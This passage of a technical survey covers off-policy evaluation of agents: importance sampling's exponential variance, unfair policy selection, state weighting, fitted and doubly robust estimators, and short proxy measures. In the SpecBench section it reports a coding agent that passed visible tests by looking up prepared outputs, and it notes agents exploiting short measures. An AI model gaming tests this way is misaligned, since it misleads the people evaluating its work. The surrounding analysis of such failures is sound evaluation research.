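These proofs show only that such tasks exist. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves a more general result for ordinary importance sampling. It assumes that the environment settles into a stable long-run pattern and that the ratios have a finite upper limit and a lower limit above zero. Under these assumptions, if the policies differ, the variance grows at least exponentially with task length once the task is long enough. The weight of a single episode almost certainly shrinks toward zero at a steady exponential rate, which in the shop example is a factor of 0.6 per day.

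With per-decision weighting, how fast the variance grows depends on when the rewards arrive. It still grows exponentially if rewards continue throughout the task and the discount factor is close enough to 1. It grows no faster than H² if the discount factor times the largest possible ratio is at most 1. In the shop, this would require a discount factor of 0.56 or less, which would count the profit on day 10 at about half a percent of its value, so the estimate would ignore most of the task.

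Per-decision weighting can even increase the variance on short tasks. In a two-step example from Liu and colleagues, it raises the variance from 0.12 to 0.24. Each reward's weight varies less, but errors in the two weighted rewards can add up instead of partly canceling. The variance cannot rise if episodes that are more likely under the target policy also tend to have higher weighted rewards.

Jiang and Xie point out that this exponential growth can occur on obviously easy tasks. Their example, which is much like the shop, has one state, two actions and a behaviour policy that chooses at random. A's log of 1,000 episodes includes about 25,000 discount days, each with a profit of 30 dollars, so a reader could work out B's return from it. Importance sampling doesn't use this regularity, because it treats every sequence of 50 decisions as a separate case. Estimators that do use it can avoid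 the exponential growth, but they need extra assumptions about the task.

### How the estimates select the wrong policy

Unbiased estimates favor neither policy on average, but an analyst chooses using a single log, and the worse policy can have the higher estimate in most logs. In the 50-day shop, B earns 400 dollars more than A, yet the ordinary estimate for B falls below A's own average return about 99% of the time.

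Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, call a selection method fair if, whenever it picks a policy, it is at least as likely to pick the best one as any other. This is unrelated to fairness between people. With two candidates, a fair method picks the better one at least half the time when it makes a choice. This is a low standard, since tossing a coin meets it.

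Direct rollouts can also fail to meet it when the better policy's gains are large but rare. But importance sampling can fail even on tasks where direct rollouts would always choose correctly. In a later, shorter version of their paper, Doroudi and colleagues give a one-step example with two actions, whose rewards are 0.1 and 1. The behaviour policy chooses the poor action 90% of the time, and the target policy always chooses the good one. With a single logged sample, the estimate of the target policy's return is zero 90% of the time, and the analyst then keeps the behaviour policy, although it is worse. If the behaviour policy chose the good action less often, the gap between the policies' true returns would be wider, but the analyst would make this mistake more often.

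They attribute the problem to skewness. The estimate for a policy unlike the behaviour policy is usually too low and occasionally far too high. Selecting by these estimates therefore tends to favour the behaviour policy and candidates that resemble it.

#### Short-sighted policies

Two candidate policies can be equally unlike the behaviour policy and still have unequal chances of being selected. Doroudi and colleagues demonstrate this with a chain of ten states. Moving left earns 1 point and returns the agent to the start. Moving right earns nothing until the agent reaches the last state, where each further move right earns 10 points. Each episode lasts 200 steps. A short-sighted candidate moves left 99% of the time and earns about 200 points per episode, while a far-sighted candidate moves right 99% of the time and earns about 1,700. The behaviour policy moves left or right at random, so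 the importance weights have the same distribution for both candidates.

With 1,000 logged episodes, the short-sighted policy had the higher estimate about 60% of the time under ordinary importance sampling and about 95% of the time under weighted importance sampling.

The weighted estimate for each candidate depends almost entirely on the logged episode that resembles it most. Among 1,000 random episodes, the one with the most left moves has about 123 of them and earns at least 123 points. The one with the most right moves still has about 77 left moves, which earn it 77 points. It earns more only if it reaches the end of the chain, which takes nine right moves in a row. The analyst is therefore comparing two nearly random episodes, and moving left earns more points in those.

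Under ordinary importance sampling, the largest weight matters more than the points. Replacing one wrong move with a right one multiplies an episode's weight by 99. The winner is therefore usually the candidate with the closer match in the log, and each candidate has nearly a 50/50 chance of having it. When the matches are equally close, the short-sighted policy tends to win.

The log contains the information the analyst needs. About 90 of the 1,000 episodes should include at least one 10-point reward, and Doroudi and colleagues note that a person who looked briefly at the data would see the pattern. Yet in this example the analyst would do better to toss a coin than to use either estimate, and weighted importance sampling is the worse of the two, even though it has the lower variance.

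#### Policies that do well in short episodes

Importance sampling can also select the wrong policy when episodes differ in length. In another example from the same paper, half of the episodes last 2 steps and half last 80. Policy X nearly always takes the action that earns a point per step in short episodes, and policy Y nearly always takes the action that earns a point per step in long ones. The behaviour policy again chooses at random. The median estimates over 100 simulations were:

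| | Direct rollouts | Ordinary importance sampling | Weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 1.39 | 0.98 | 1.98 |
| Policy Y | 39.52 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

Policy Y's return is about 28 times policy X's, but its ordinary importance sampling estimate is about a hundredth of X's. Y earns nearly all its points in the long, 80-step episodes, which typically have weights of around 10⁻⁵⁶ and so have almost no effect on the estimate. Weighted importance sampling roughly doubles both estimates, because it divides by the sum of the weights, to which half of the episodes contribute almost nothing. In further simulations with 1,000 episodes, both methods chose X more often than Y even when the long episodes had only 20 steps.

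Shen, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *State Relevance for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that, in general, each additional ratio lowers the expected logarithm of the weight, so longer episodes tend to have smaller weights even if the target policy is more likely to produce them. The logged data contain few ratios far above 1 and many small ones, because the behaviour policy rarely takes actions that are much more likely under the target policy.

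Importance sampling's overweighting of short episodes matters most when the agent influences how long an episode lasts. Doroudi and colleagues give the examples of a student who can stop using an educational game and a user who can leave a conversation. A bad policy may drive people away and so produce the short episodes that get too much weight. A similar problem could arise with an AI agent that gives up early on difficult tasks.

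### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to refuse to choose when the log isn't informative enough. Doroudi and colleagues prove that ordinary importance sampling is fair if

w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ ≤ Δ√(2n/ln 2).

Here w₁ and w₂ are the largest possible weights for the two policies, M₁ and M₂ are their largest possible returns, Δ is the true gap, and no return is below zero. If the condition doesn't hold, the algorithm reports that no fair comparison is possible. The analyst must supply a value for Δ, much as in a sample-size calculation, and the guarantee can fail if the true gap is smaller than that value.

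However, the algorithm will rarely make a choice on a long task. For agents A and B in a 5-day version of the shop, the condition requires about 1,900 episodes. In the 50-day shop, the largest possible weight is 1.8⁵⁰, or about 6 × 10¹², and the condition requires more than 10²⁶ episodes. Doroudi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, because it allows for the worst possible distribution of estimates. A tighter bound would reduce the number of episodes required, but it wouldn't add the episodes that are missing from the data.

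They also describe a *safe* algorithm that doesn't require a guess about the gap. It chooses a policy only if its estimate is ahead by more than a margin, which depends on the largest possible weights and returns and on the number of episodes. The analyst can set the margin so that, for example, the algorithm chooses the worse policy at most 5% of the time. This guarantee is weaker than fairness, because an algorithm could meet it by choosing the worse policy in 4% of logs, the better one in 1%, and neither in the remaining 95%. Because the largest possible weights are enormous on long tasks, the algorithm will nearly always choose neither policy there.

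A more practical remedy addresses only differences in episode length. The analyst groups the episodes by length and calculates a separate weighted estimate for each group, so long episodes are weighted only against other long episodes. The analyst then averages the estimates in proportion to how common each length is. If the policy has no effect on length, these proportions can come from the log. In the example with short and long episodes, this method always chose the same policy as direct rollouts.

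If the policy does affect length, the analyst needs to know how often the target policy would produce each length, which can't be read directly from the log. Doroudi and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that takes the T-th root of each T-step episode's weight, so that long and short episodes have weights of similar size. They tested it on a task in which policy Y's episodes last about five times as long as policy X's, while X earns between 1 and 6 times as much per step. The two policies are equally good when X earns 5 times as much. The rule usually chose the better policy, but it sometimes chose the worse one when X earned 3 times as much, and did so more than half the time when X earned 4 times as much. Ordinary and weighted importance sampling were unfair at every setting.

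Grouping episodes by length has no theoretical guarantee. Shen and colleagues point out that if few episodes have the same length, each group is small and its weighted estimate is badly biased, and that the distribution of lengths under the target policy is hard to estimate. Their method instead leaves out the ratios for decisions that don't affect the return.

Grouping also does not reduce short-sighted selection when all episodes have the same length. The 200-step chain has only one group, so the method is identical to weighted importance sampling and would still choose the short-sighted policy about 95% of the time.

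## Estimators that avoid exponential growth, and what they assume

Importance sampling fails on long tasks because it multiplies one ratio for every decision. Other estimators multiply fewer ratios, or none, but require extra assumptions about the task. In the 50-day shop, where agent A tosses a coin each morning and agent B chooses the discount 90% of the time, a correct assumption reduces the standard error from about $11 million to about $6. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate can look just as precise and still favor the worse agent.

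### Treating routines as single decisions

Suppose both agents set their prices for five days at a time. A 50-day episode then contains 10 decisions instead of 50, and the mean squared weight falls from 5.5 × 10¹⁰ to 141. Guo and colleagues analyze such policies, which choose among multi-step routines called *options*. If every routine lasts at least J steps and works the same way under both policies, the worst-case variance grows as 2 to the power H/J instead of 2 to the power H.

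The growth is still exponential. With five-day prices, 1,000 logged episodes have an effective sample size of only about 7. The reduction is larger if both policies choose routines with the same probabilities and differ only inside some of them, because only the steps inside the changed routines need weights. If a changed routine takes three steps and occurs once per episode, the weight is a product of three ratios, however long the episode is.

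An analyst can also split episodes at a routine that always ends in the same distribution of states. In Guo and colleagues' simulated taxi task, the passenger is equally likely to be at any of four places, so the taxi's location just after the pickup has the same distribution under every policy. The analyst can estimate the returns before and after the pickup separately and add them, which roughly halves the number of ratios in each product.

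All this requires that the agents actually choose whole routines. An analyst can't group agent A's daily coin tosses into five-day blocks afterwards, because B would set different prices within each block. With language-model agents, a fixed script that both versions call counts as a routine, but a plan that each version writes from scratch does not. The assumption has failed if the logged steps inside a supposedly shared routine differ between versions.

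### Weighting states instead of histories

A different approach is to weight each day by itself, without considering how the agent got there. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, multiply each reward by

(how often B visits the state ÷ how often A visits it) × (B's probability of the action ÷ A's).

They illustrate this with states arranged in a ring. The behaviour policy usually moves clockwise and the target policy usually moves counterclockwise, but both visit every state equally often, so the first factor is 1. If each policy moves in its usual direction 90% of the time, the mean squared weight is about 8 at any task length. The mean squared weight for whole histories of 50 steps would be about 10⁴⁵.

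The simplified shop has only one state, so each day's weight is 1.8 or 0.2. The estimate from 1,000 episodes then has a standard error of about 6 dollars, the same as that of the average of 53 fresh rollouts of B.

In most tasks the analyst has to estimate how often B would visit each state relative to A. The correct ratios satisfy a balance condition, in which each state's ratio equals the average of the previous state's ratio times the action's ratio, taken over the logged steps that led to that state. The log may contain only one such step, which is too few to estimate this average reliably, so Liu, Tang and colleagues search for ratios that show no imbalance when checked with a large set of test functions. The method requires A to sometimes visit every state that B visits, and the recorded state to include everything that affects what happens next.

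The second requirement is easy to violate. Suppose customers stock up during discounts, so a discount day earns 30 dollars after a full-price day but 5 after another discount day. Over 50 days, A now earns about 694 dollars on average and B about 408. An analyst who leaves yesterday's price out of the state sees that discount days in A's log earn about 18 dollars on average, and estimates that B would earn 849 dollars. More episodes would reduce the variance of this estimate without correcting the error.

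Adding yesterday's price to the state corrects the error and raises the largest weight from 1.8 to 1.8², or 3.24. If the prices of the last ten days all mattered, each weight would be a product of up to 11 ratios, and if every earlier price mattered, the product would again cover the whole history. The analyst can test for missing information by checking whether earlier events help predict the next profit or state once the current state is known. In this example, sorting the discount days by the previous day's price would reveal the problem.

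### Shorter products don't always reduce the variance

On short tasks, state weighting can increase the variance, as per-decision weighting can. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that this can happen even if the analyst knows the exact state ratios, because errors at different steps may no longer cancel. In one of their two-step examples, the variance is 0.23 with whole-history weights, 0.27 with per-decision weights and 0.32 with state weights. In another, per-decision weights give the lowest variance, 0.45, compared with 0.52 for state weights and 0.54 for whole-history weights.

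With exact ratios, the variance of state weighting grows no faster than H² if the state and action ratios are bounded and the distributions of visited states change smoothly enough. Under the conditions described earlier, the variance of whole-history and per-decision weighting still grows exponentially.

Variance can grow as H² without making long tasks harder to evaluate. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill give an example in which the first action leads to one of two chains of states, one earning a point per step and the other earning nothing. The behaviour policy chooses between them at random, and the target policy always picks the rewarding chain. A single episode's estimate is either zero or twice the true return, so its standard deviation equals the true return at any length. The relative error and the number of episodes needed for a given relative precision therefore don't depend on task length.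 When the analyst has to estimate the ratios, errors in those estimates add to the total error and may grow with task length.

### Fitted values and learned models

*Fitted Q evaluation* uses no weights. The analyst trains a model to predict the next reward from the current state and action, then uses its predictions to train a model of the next two rewards, and continues until the predictions cover the whole task. At each stage, the value of the next state is an average over the actions B would choose there. In the original shop, a few episodes would be enough to estimate that discounts earn 30 dollars and full-price days earn 10, and to correctly estimate B's return at 1,400 dollars. The analyst can also train a simulator on the log and run B in it.

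Both methods need a complete state and enough logged examples of B's actions. In the shop where customers stock up, fitted values that leave out yesterday's price give 849 dollars, the same wrong answer as state weighting. Comparing the same method's estimate of A's return with A's actual average is a useful test, but it would not detect this mistake, because the estimate for A would be correct.

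A poor choice of model can also bring back exponential growth. Suppose a task has no rewards, and every day, quiet or busy, is followed by a busy day. The analyst's model assumes that a busy day is worth exactly twice as much as a quiet one, which holds because the true values are all zero. Now suppose an early error values a quiet day at 1 dollar and a busy day at 2. At the next stage, the analyst fits the model to a value of 2 for both kinds of day, because both lead to a busy day. If the log contains equal numbers of each, the best fit is 1.2 for quiet days and 2.4 for busy ones. The error grows by 20% per step, or about 9,100-fold over 50 steps. It would not grow if the log contained only busy days, which make up nearly all the days under the target policy. Estimates that keep growing at each stage, or fall outside the range of possible returns, are a sign of this problem.

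### Doubly robust estimates

A *doubly robust* estimate starts with the fitted value of the first state and uses importance weights to correct it. For one episode it is

V(s₁) + the sum over days of w(t) × [r(t) + V(next state) − Q(state, action)].

V is the predicted future return from a state, Q is the predicted future return after taking a particular action in that state, and w(t) is the product of the ratios up to day t. The expression in square brackets is the difference between what happened and what the model predicted. If the analyst knows both policies' action probabilities and fits the model on separate data, the estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor. A good model makes the corrections small, which reduces the variance.

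The weights still multiply whatever the model can't predict. Suppose each day's profit in the original shop also has a random part with a standard deviation of 5 dollars. Even with a perfect model, the doubly robust estimate from 1,000 episodes has a true standard error of about 60,000 dollars. The analyst couldn't tell this from most logs, because nearly all their weights on later days are close to zero. Guo and colleagues note that on long tasks such estimates either have high variance or rely entirely on the model. The analyst can tell which by checking the corrections. If they are negligible, the estimate is just the model's prediction, and if one episode supplies most of their total, the estimate is too noisy to use.

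### Where the exponential cost returns

Many agents see only part of the situation and base their actions on everything they have seen so far. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, note that analysts often handle this by treating the whole history as the state. The state ratio then becomes the ratio for the entire sequence, which again grows exponentially.

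They also prove that no *model-free* method can, in general, evaluate such target policies with a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with task length. A model-free method, as they define it, looks up the target policy's action probabilities only for histories in the log. Importance sampling, state weighting and fitted Q evaluation are all model-free in this sense. The target policy may act differently on histories missing from the log, and a long task has far too many histories to record.

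A learned simulator avoids this obstacle because the analyst can run the target policy on simulated histories. Zhang and Jiang prove that this works if the log covers the hidden states well and the analyst's candidate models include the true one. They also require either that the behaviour policy does not depend on its own history or that each single observation provides enough information about the hidden state. They left open the case where neither is true.

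Jajoo (2026) proved in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* that the number of logged episodes needed can grow exponentially with task length when the logging policy depends on history. In the example, two corridors look identical, and at each step the agent can continue in its corridor or pass through a gate into a particular corridor. The two possible worlds differ only in which corridor the agent enters if its first action is to continue. The target policy never uses a gate, so its chance of a reward at the end is 25% in one world and 75% in the other. Once a logged agent passes through a gate, the rest of its episode gives no information about which world it is in.

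The behaviour policy takes every action with probability at least one in six and visits both corridors often, but over 24 steps it avoids all the gates in only about one episode in 22,500. Telling the two worlds apart with 90% confidence takes 43 episodes at 4 steps and 143,982 at 24 steps, even with the best possible estimator and complete descriptions of both worlds. Seven new rollouts of the target policy would be enough at any length. *Revealing After Overwriting* (2026) gives another exponential lower bound for behaviour policies that depend on history.

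These are worst cases, and many tasks are easier because old events stop mattering. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability* (2021) shows that an analyst can weight by only the recent history if the effect of past events fades quickly enough and the policies overlap. The error shrinks more slowly than usual as the data grow, and no method can improve on that rate in general.

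Language-model agents are close to the hard case. Their next action can depend on the whole transcript, including instructions, notes and tool results from hours earlier, and two long transcripts are almost never identical. The files in a software project may describe the environment completely but don't determine what the agent will do next. The actions of the agents that produced the log also depend on their histories, as in Jajoo's example. An analyst could summarize the transcript, but would have to show that the summary leaves out nothing relevant.

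### Which estimators rank policies best?

Early comparisons used simulated tasks with simpler policies. Udagawa, Kiyohara and colleagues report in *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* that the most accurate estimator in a 2019 study by Voloshin and colleagues changed with the amount of data and the difference between the policies. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill report that the same study found state weighting was sometimes less accurate than ordinary importance sampling.

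Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared estimators for choosing among 96 treatment policies in a simulation of sepsis. A random policy choosing among eight treatments generated the log of 10,000 episodes, each at most 20 steps long. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the policies in the right order, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if they reverse the order. Fitted Q evaluation did best, at 0.89. They note that a 2021 benchmark of control tasks by Fu and colleagues also found it the most consistent method.

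*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* tested language-model agents on four benchmarks and found likelihood ratios spanning 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The paper's method, ADWM, converts each observation into a list of numbers and learns to generate the next one. The target agent then runs in this simulator, choosing an action after each simulated observation.

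| Estimator | Rank correlation, sepsis policies | Average rank correlation, language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Learned simulator | 0.66 | 0.82 (ADWM) |
| Doubly robust | 0.64 | −0.15 |
| Ordinary importance sampling | not tested | −0.61 |

Fitted values probably worked on the sepsis task because it had a complete state, few actions and a log that covered them well. For the language-model agents, the score for weighted importance sampling overstates its performance, because some of its high correlations came from ties between weights too small for the computer to represent.

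ADWM's lead is encouraging but uncertain. Five of its six correlations are based on only five policies each, and one has a 95% interval from −0.91 to 1.00. Those five policies were versions of a single agent that took random actions 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, and ranking them is probably easier than ranking five good agents. The sixth test used ten policies based on two agents, and the correlation was 0.81, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.00.

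An estimator can rank policies usefully even when its value estimates are poor. Tang and Wiens's learned simulator gave nearly every policy a value close to zero, but its ranking was still useful. For each of their main estimators, the five top-ranked policies nearly always included one about as good as the best available. Fitted Q evaluation takes a lot of computation because it needs a new series of models for every candidate, so they first used weighted importance sampling to reduce the 96 policies to 24. Using fitted Q evaluation to choose among those 24 worked at least as well as using it on all 96, except when the log was very small.

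### Adding a few fresh runs to the log

If the log lacks the situations that matter, the analyst can collect them. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* describes a method called CAD, which combines operational logs with a small number of test runs, or probes. It estimates how often the target policy would visit each combination of state and action, then designs a probe policy that visits the combinations the log lacks. The design minimizes the sum of

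(target policy's visit frequency)² ÷ (combined visit frequency of log and probes).

This sum is the mean squared state weight, so minimizing it maximizes the approximate effective sample size. After each batch of probes, the method updates its estimates and designs the next batch.

The first test was a grid of 15 squares, where the target policy's true return was 3.02. With 100 logged episodes and no probes, state weighting had a typical error of 2.97. Adding five rollouts of the target policy reduced the error to 0.86, and adding five designed probes reduced it to 0.29. With 50 extra runs, the errors were almost equal, at 0.14 and 0.13.

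In a driving simulator with 1,000 logged episodes, 50 designed probes gave about half the error of 50 target-policy rollouts, but with 200 of each there was no clear difference. Designed probes kept their advantage longer in a simulated moon landing, where their mean squared error with 200 runs was 24, compared with 55 for target-policy rollouts. All these results pool the extra runs with the log, so they don't show how accurate a simple average of the target-policy rollouts alone would have been. The method also needs a usable description of the state, and none of the tests involved language-model agents.

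### Choosing a method

The analyst should first calculate the effective sample size with whole-history weights and check that the average weight is close to 1. If the effective sample size is at least the number of rollouts a direct test would need, weighted importance sampling is a reasonable choice because it doesn't require a complete state.

The analyst next checks whether the recorded state is complete. If adding earlier events doesn't improve predictions and the log covers the target policy's actions, the analyst can use state weighting or fitted values. Using both is better, because a disagreement between them would reveal a problem. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because a missing variable can bias both estimates in the same way.

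If the logs come from several earlier agents, the analyst can also check an estimator by using it to predict one agent's return from the others' episodes and comparing the result with that agent's actual average. Udagawa and colleagues warn that this often picks the wrong estimator if the earlier agents are unlike the new one. Their alternative splits the log into two parts that differ much as the old and new policies do, but they developed it for single decisions, not long episodes.

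Before building any of these estimators, the analyst should work out how many fresh rollouts a direct test would need. In the original 100-day comparison, it needs 63 rollouts of each agent. If a log already contains 1,000 episodes of agent A under the same conditions, about 32 rollouts of agent B are enough, with no importance weights or assumptions about the state. When there are many candidates, the analyst can use the log to choose a few and run only those. If fresh rollouts are too dangerous and the log fails both checks, the analyst should report that there isn't enough data to determine which policy is better.

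## Replacing the long outcome with a shorter measure

When full-length rollouts take too long or vary too much, the examiner can score something available sooner, such as the balance on day 25 or the number of subtasks an agent has finished. Such a *short measure* is usually less noisy than the final outcome, but it may rank the agents in the wrong order, and more data can't correct that.

Suppose agent A's expected final score is 2 points higher than agent B's, and the examiner can afford enough rollouts for a standard error of 4 points on the difference. The long outcome then picks the better agent 69% of the time. A short measure that keeps 60% of the gap, with a standard error of 1 point, picks it 88% of the time. But if B exploits the short measure and leads on it by 1.2 points, the examiner will usually choose B, and extra rollouts make this mistake more certain:

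| Rollouts | Long outcome is right | Short measure is right, if it keeps 60% of the gap | Short measure is right, if the gap reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned number | 69% | 88% | 12% |
| 4 times as many | 84% | 99% | 0.8% |
| 16 times as many | 98% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The short measure's standard error is a quarter of the long outcome's, so it is the better guide to this pair if it keeps more than a quarter of the gap. An examiner rarely knows that share for a new pair, but can estimate from past candidates how well the two measures usually agree. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a short measure as the correlation between its observed scores and the true long-run values. Their formula is equivalent to

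quality = alignment × √reliability,

where alignment is the correlation between the candidates' true values on the two measures. Take a long outcome with a reliability of 0.2 and a short measure with a reliability of 0.8 and an alignment of 0.8. Their qualities are 0.45 and 0.72. If all the values are normally distributed, the long outcome puts a random pair of agents in the right order 65% of the time and the short measure 75%. With 16 times as many rollouts, the long outcome is right 85% of the time and the short measure only 79%.

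The best short measure depends on the size of the experiment. Tripuraneni and colleagues compared three short measures across 307 experiments on a recommendation system. One measure gave a significant result in 37% of the experiments but often disagreed with the long-run outcome. Another agreed with it much better but was significant in only 6%. Their method combined the measures and, for larger experiments, gave more weight to the noisier ones that agreed better with the long-run outcome.

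### Stopping early and discounting

Cutting every run off at day h preserves the ranking if the agent that is ahead on average at day h is also ahead at the end. This condition does not hold for Agent C, with its $300 freezer, at any cutoff before day 75.

Discounting preserves the ranking of two policies if the discounted gap between them has the same sign as the undiscounted gap. Over 100 days with a discount factor of 0.99, C's extra earnings of 4 dollars a day are worth 254 dollars, which is less than the freezer cost. C ranks higher only if the discount factor is above about 0.994.

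An examiner who wants a discounted return can save rollouts by mixing run lengths. In *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Reinforcement Learning*, Poiani, Metelli and Restelli (2023) average each day's reward over the runs that reach that day, then add up the discounted averages. The estimate is unbiased as long as at least one run goes to the end. The paper also gives a schedule of run lengths that approximately minimizes the width of a confidence interval valid for any task and policy.

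For 100-day runs, a discount factor of 0.95 and a budget of 6,300 simulated days, their formula gives about 320 runs, of which about 25 continue to day 50. The interval for the discounted return is about 40% narrower than with 63 full runs. However, the discounted return may be the wrong thing to estimate, because it counts a dollar earned on day 50 as only 8 cents and turns agent C's 100-dollar lead into a deficit of about 220 dollars.

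Poiani and colleagues added this schedule to a learning algorithm that controlled a dam, a robot arm and a supply chain. The algorithm learned better policies on all three, and the improvement grew as the discount factor fell. They acknowledge that full-length runs are preferable when the only reward comes at the end, as in most pass-or-fail tasks. *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Policy Evaluation* (2024) adapts the lengths during data collection, and its variance formula also includes each step's reward variance and the covariances between steps. An examiner who can estimate these can direct more runs to the noisy parts of a task.

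An examiner who uses full-length logs to check whether a cutoff or discount factor keeps the ranking should take the short score and the full score from different runs. If two equally good agents have independent daily noise, whichever leads on day 25 will also lead on day 100 two-thirds of the time, because the first 25 days are part of the 100. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) calls this correlated measurement error. One of its remedies is to split the data, taking the short measure from one half and the long outcome from the other.

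### Partial credit for subtasks

A task that nearly every agent fails can still distinguish between agents if the examiner gives credit for completed parts. Partial credit gives the same ranking as full completion if agents that earn more credit are also more likely to complete the whole task. This condition fails if an agent completes parts that don't work together.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30 programming tasks, from a parser with about 1,500 lines of code to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. Agents could see and repeatedly run tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked combinations of the same features. For example, the visible tests for a database checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, but a hidden test might require both in one query. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones,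 because its grouping code couldn't use columns from a joined table.

The gap between the two pass rates tended to grow with program size. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, though the fit was loose (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

The visible tests also failed to separate the models. Nearly all of them passed almost every visible test, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. A measure on which every agent scores close to 100% has little noise but shows almost none of the true gap between agents.

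Selection sometimes made the result worse. In one task, a coding agent had to write a compiler, and a search program kept the version that passed the most visible tests. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version looked up each test program in a table of outputs that the agent had prepared with an existing compiler. The search chose this version because it passed 97% of the visible tests, although it passed none of the hidden ones.

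Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between pass rates *reward hacking*, meaning that an agent scores well without doing what the user wants. That label is too broad, because an honestly written program can also produce a difference. If each of its features works 90% of the time, independently of the others, a test that needs three of them will pass only 73% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that didn't work together. Both kinds of failure still make the visible score misleading for an examiner choosing between programs.

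When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests of feature combinations, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task rose by 25 points. An examiner can check a partial-credit score by grouping full-length runs with similar credit and comparing how often each agent's runs in a group complete the whole task. If one agent's runs complete it much less often, the score overstates that agent's chance of completing the task relative to the others.

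### Predicting the long outcome from early signals

The examiner can also combine several short measures into a forecast of the long outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) uses a data set that contains both the short measures and the long outcome to predict the outcome from the measures, and calls this prediction the *surrogate index*. In a new experiment that records only the short measures, the difference between the two groups' average predictions estimates the difference in their long outcomes.

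The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The first is that the groups are comparable at the start, which random assignment guarantees. An examiner can easily meet this condition by running each agent from randomly chosen starting states. The second, called *surrogacy*, is that once the early signals are known, knowing which agent produced them doesn't help predict the final outcome. The third is that the signals predict the outcome in the same way in both data sets.

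If the only signal is the day-25 balance, agent C violates surrogacy, because it will finish ahead of rivals with the same balance. Adding the shop's equipment to the signals could correct this, provided the older data include shops with freezers. Surrogacy can be tested on runs that record the final outcome and the agent's identity as well as the early signals, but not on the early signals alone.

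Athey and colleagues applied the method to a job-training program in California that had followed participants for nine years. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and predicted them using the relationship between early and late outcomes at three other locations. Six quarters of data gave an estimate close to the actual long-run effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller.

An examiner who only needs the correct ranking can rely on weaker conditions, which *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) takes from earlier work. For a new agent and an old one, they are:

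- for each agent, runs with higher early scores tend to finish better;
- the new agent is at least as likely as the old one to exceed any given early score;
- among runs with the same early score, the new agent tends to finish better than the old one.

If these three conditions hold, an early lead for the new agent implies a final lead. All three can be checked on full-length runs. A rival of agent C would fail the third, because it leads early but finishes behind C from the same balance.

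The average of a short-term measure can also improve while the long-term outcome gets worse. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that makes loyal subscribers much more active and slightly reduces activity among those likely to cancel, so average activity rises but more people leave.

### How often early results point the wrong way

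Most of the evidence comes from experiments by online companies, which often have to decide after two weeks whether a change will help over months. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, compared 14-day predictions with 63-day results for 1,098 variants in 200 experiments at Netflix. Of the variants that Netflix would have launched based on the predictions, 79% also had a significant benefit at 63 days, and none was significantly harmful. These launches would have included 65% of the variants that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results.

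Zhang and colleagues also report that the two methods reached the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But always answering "no clear difference" would have matched about 79% of the 63-day results, because that share was not significant. The 95% figure also seems slightly too high. About 86.5% of the predictions were not significant, 7.5 points more than for the 63-day results, so the two methods could agree at most 92.5% of the time. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, so some of the agreement comes from random variation that both measures share.

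Even so, the shorter test may be the better choice. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a team whose tests find 65% of the good variants must run about 53% more experiments to achieve the same total gain, but that cutting tests from two months to two weeks could let it run up to four times as many.

Sigerson and colleagues report the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought effects rarely change sign between the short and long run, and that published examples make reversals look more common than they are because reversals are more interesting. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest short measure, the early value of the long-run outcome itself. But they noted that systematic public evidence is scarce, and companies usually stop experiments early when effects are very large, so the experiments that run for a long time are not typical.

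The reversals they list tend to involve changes that attract attention or money at the expense of quality. When Facebook turned off filters against clickbait and similar content for some users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked sensational videos lower, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months.

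How the examiner uses the early results also matters. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing a policy to raise 18-month revenue. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. But a policy optimized directly for revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the existing one.

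AI agents may produce more reversals than website changes do. Most website experiments change one feature, whereas two agents can follow completely different plans, and training an agent on a short measure rewards it for exploiting that measure. Sigerson and colleagues give an example of people exploiting one. If users who return after seven days usually stay for months, a team might adopt seven-day return as its measure and raise it by sending a notification every seven days, which may not increase long-term use.

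### Judging steps instead of results

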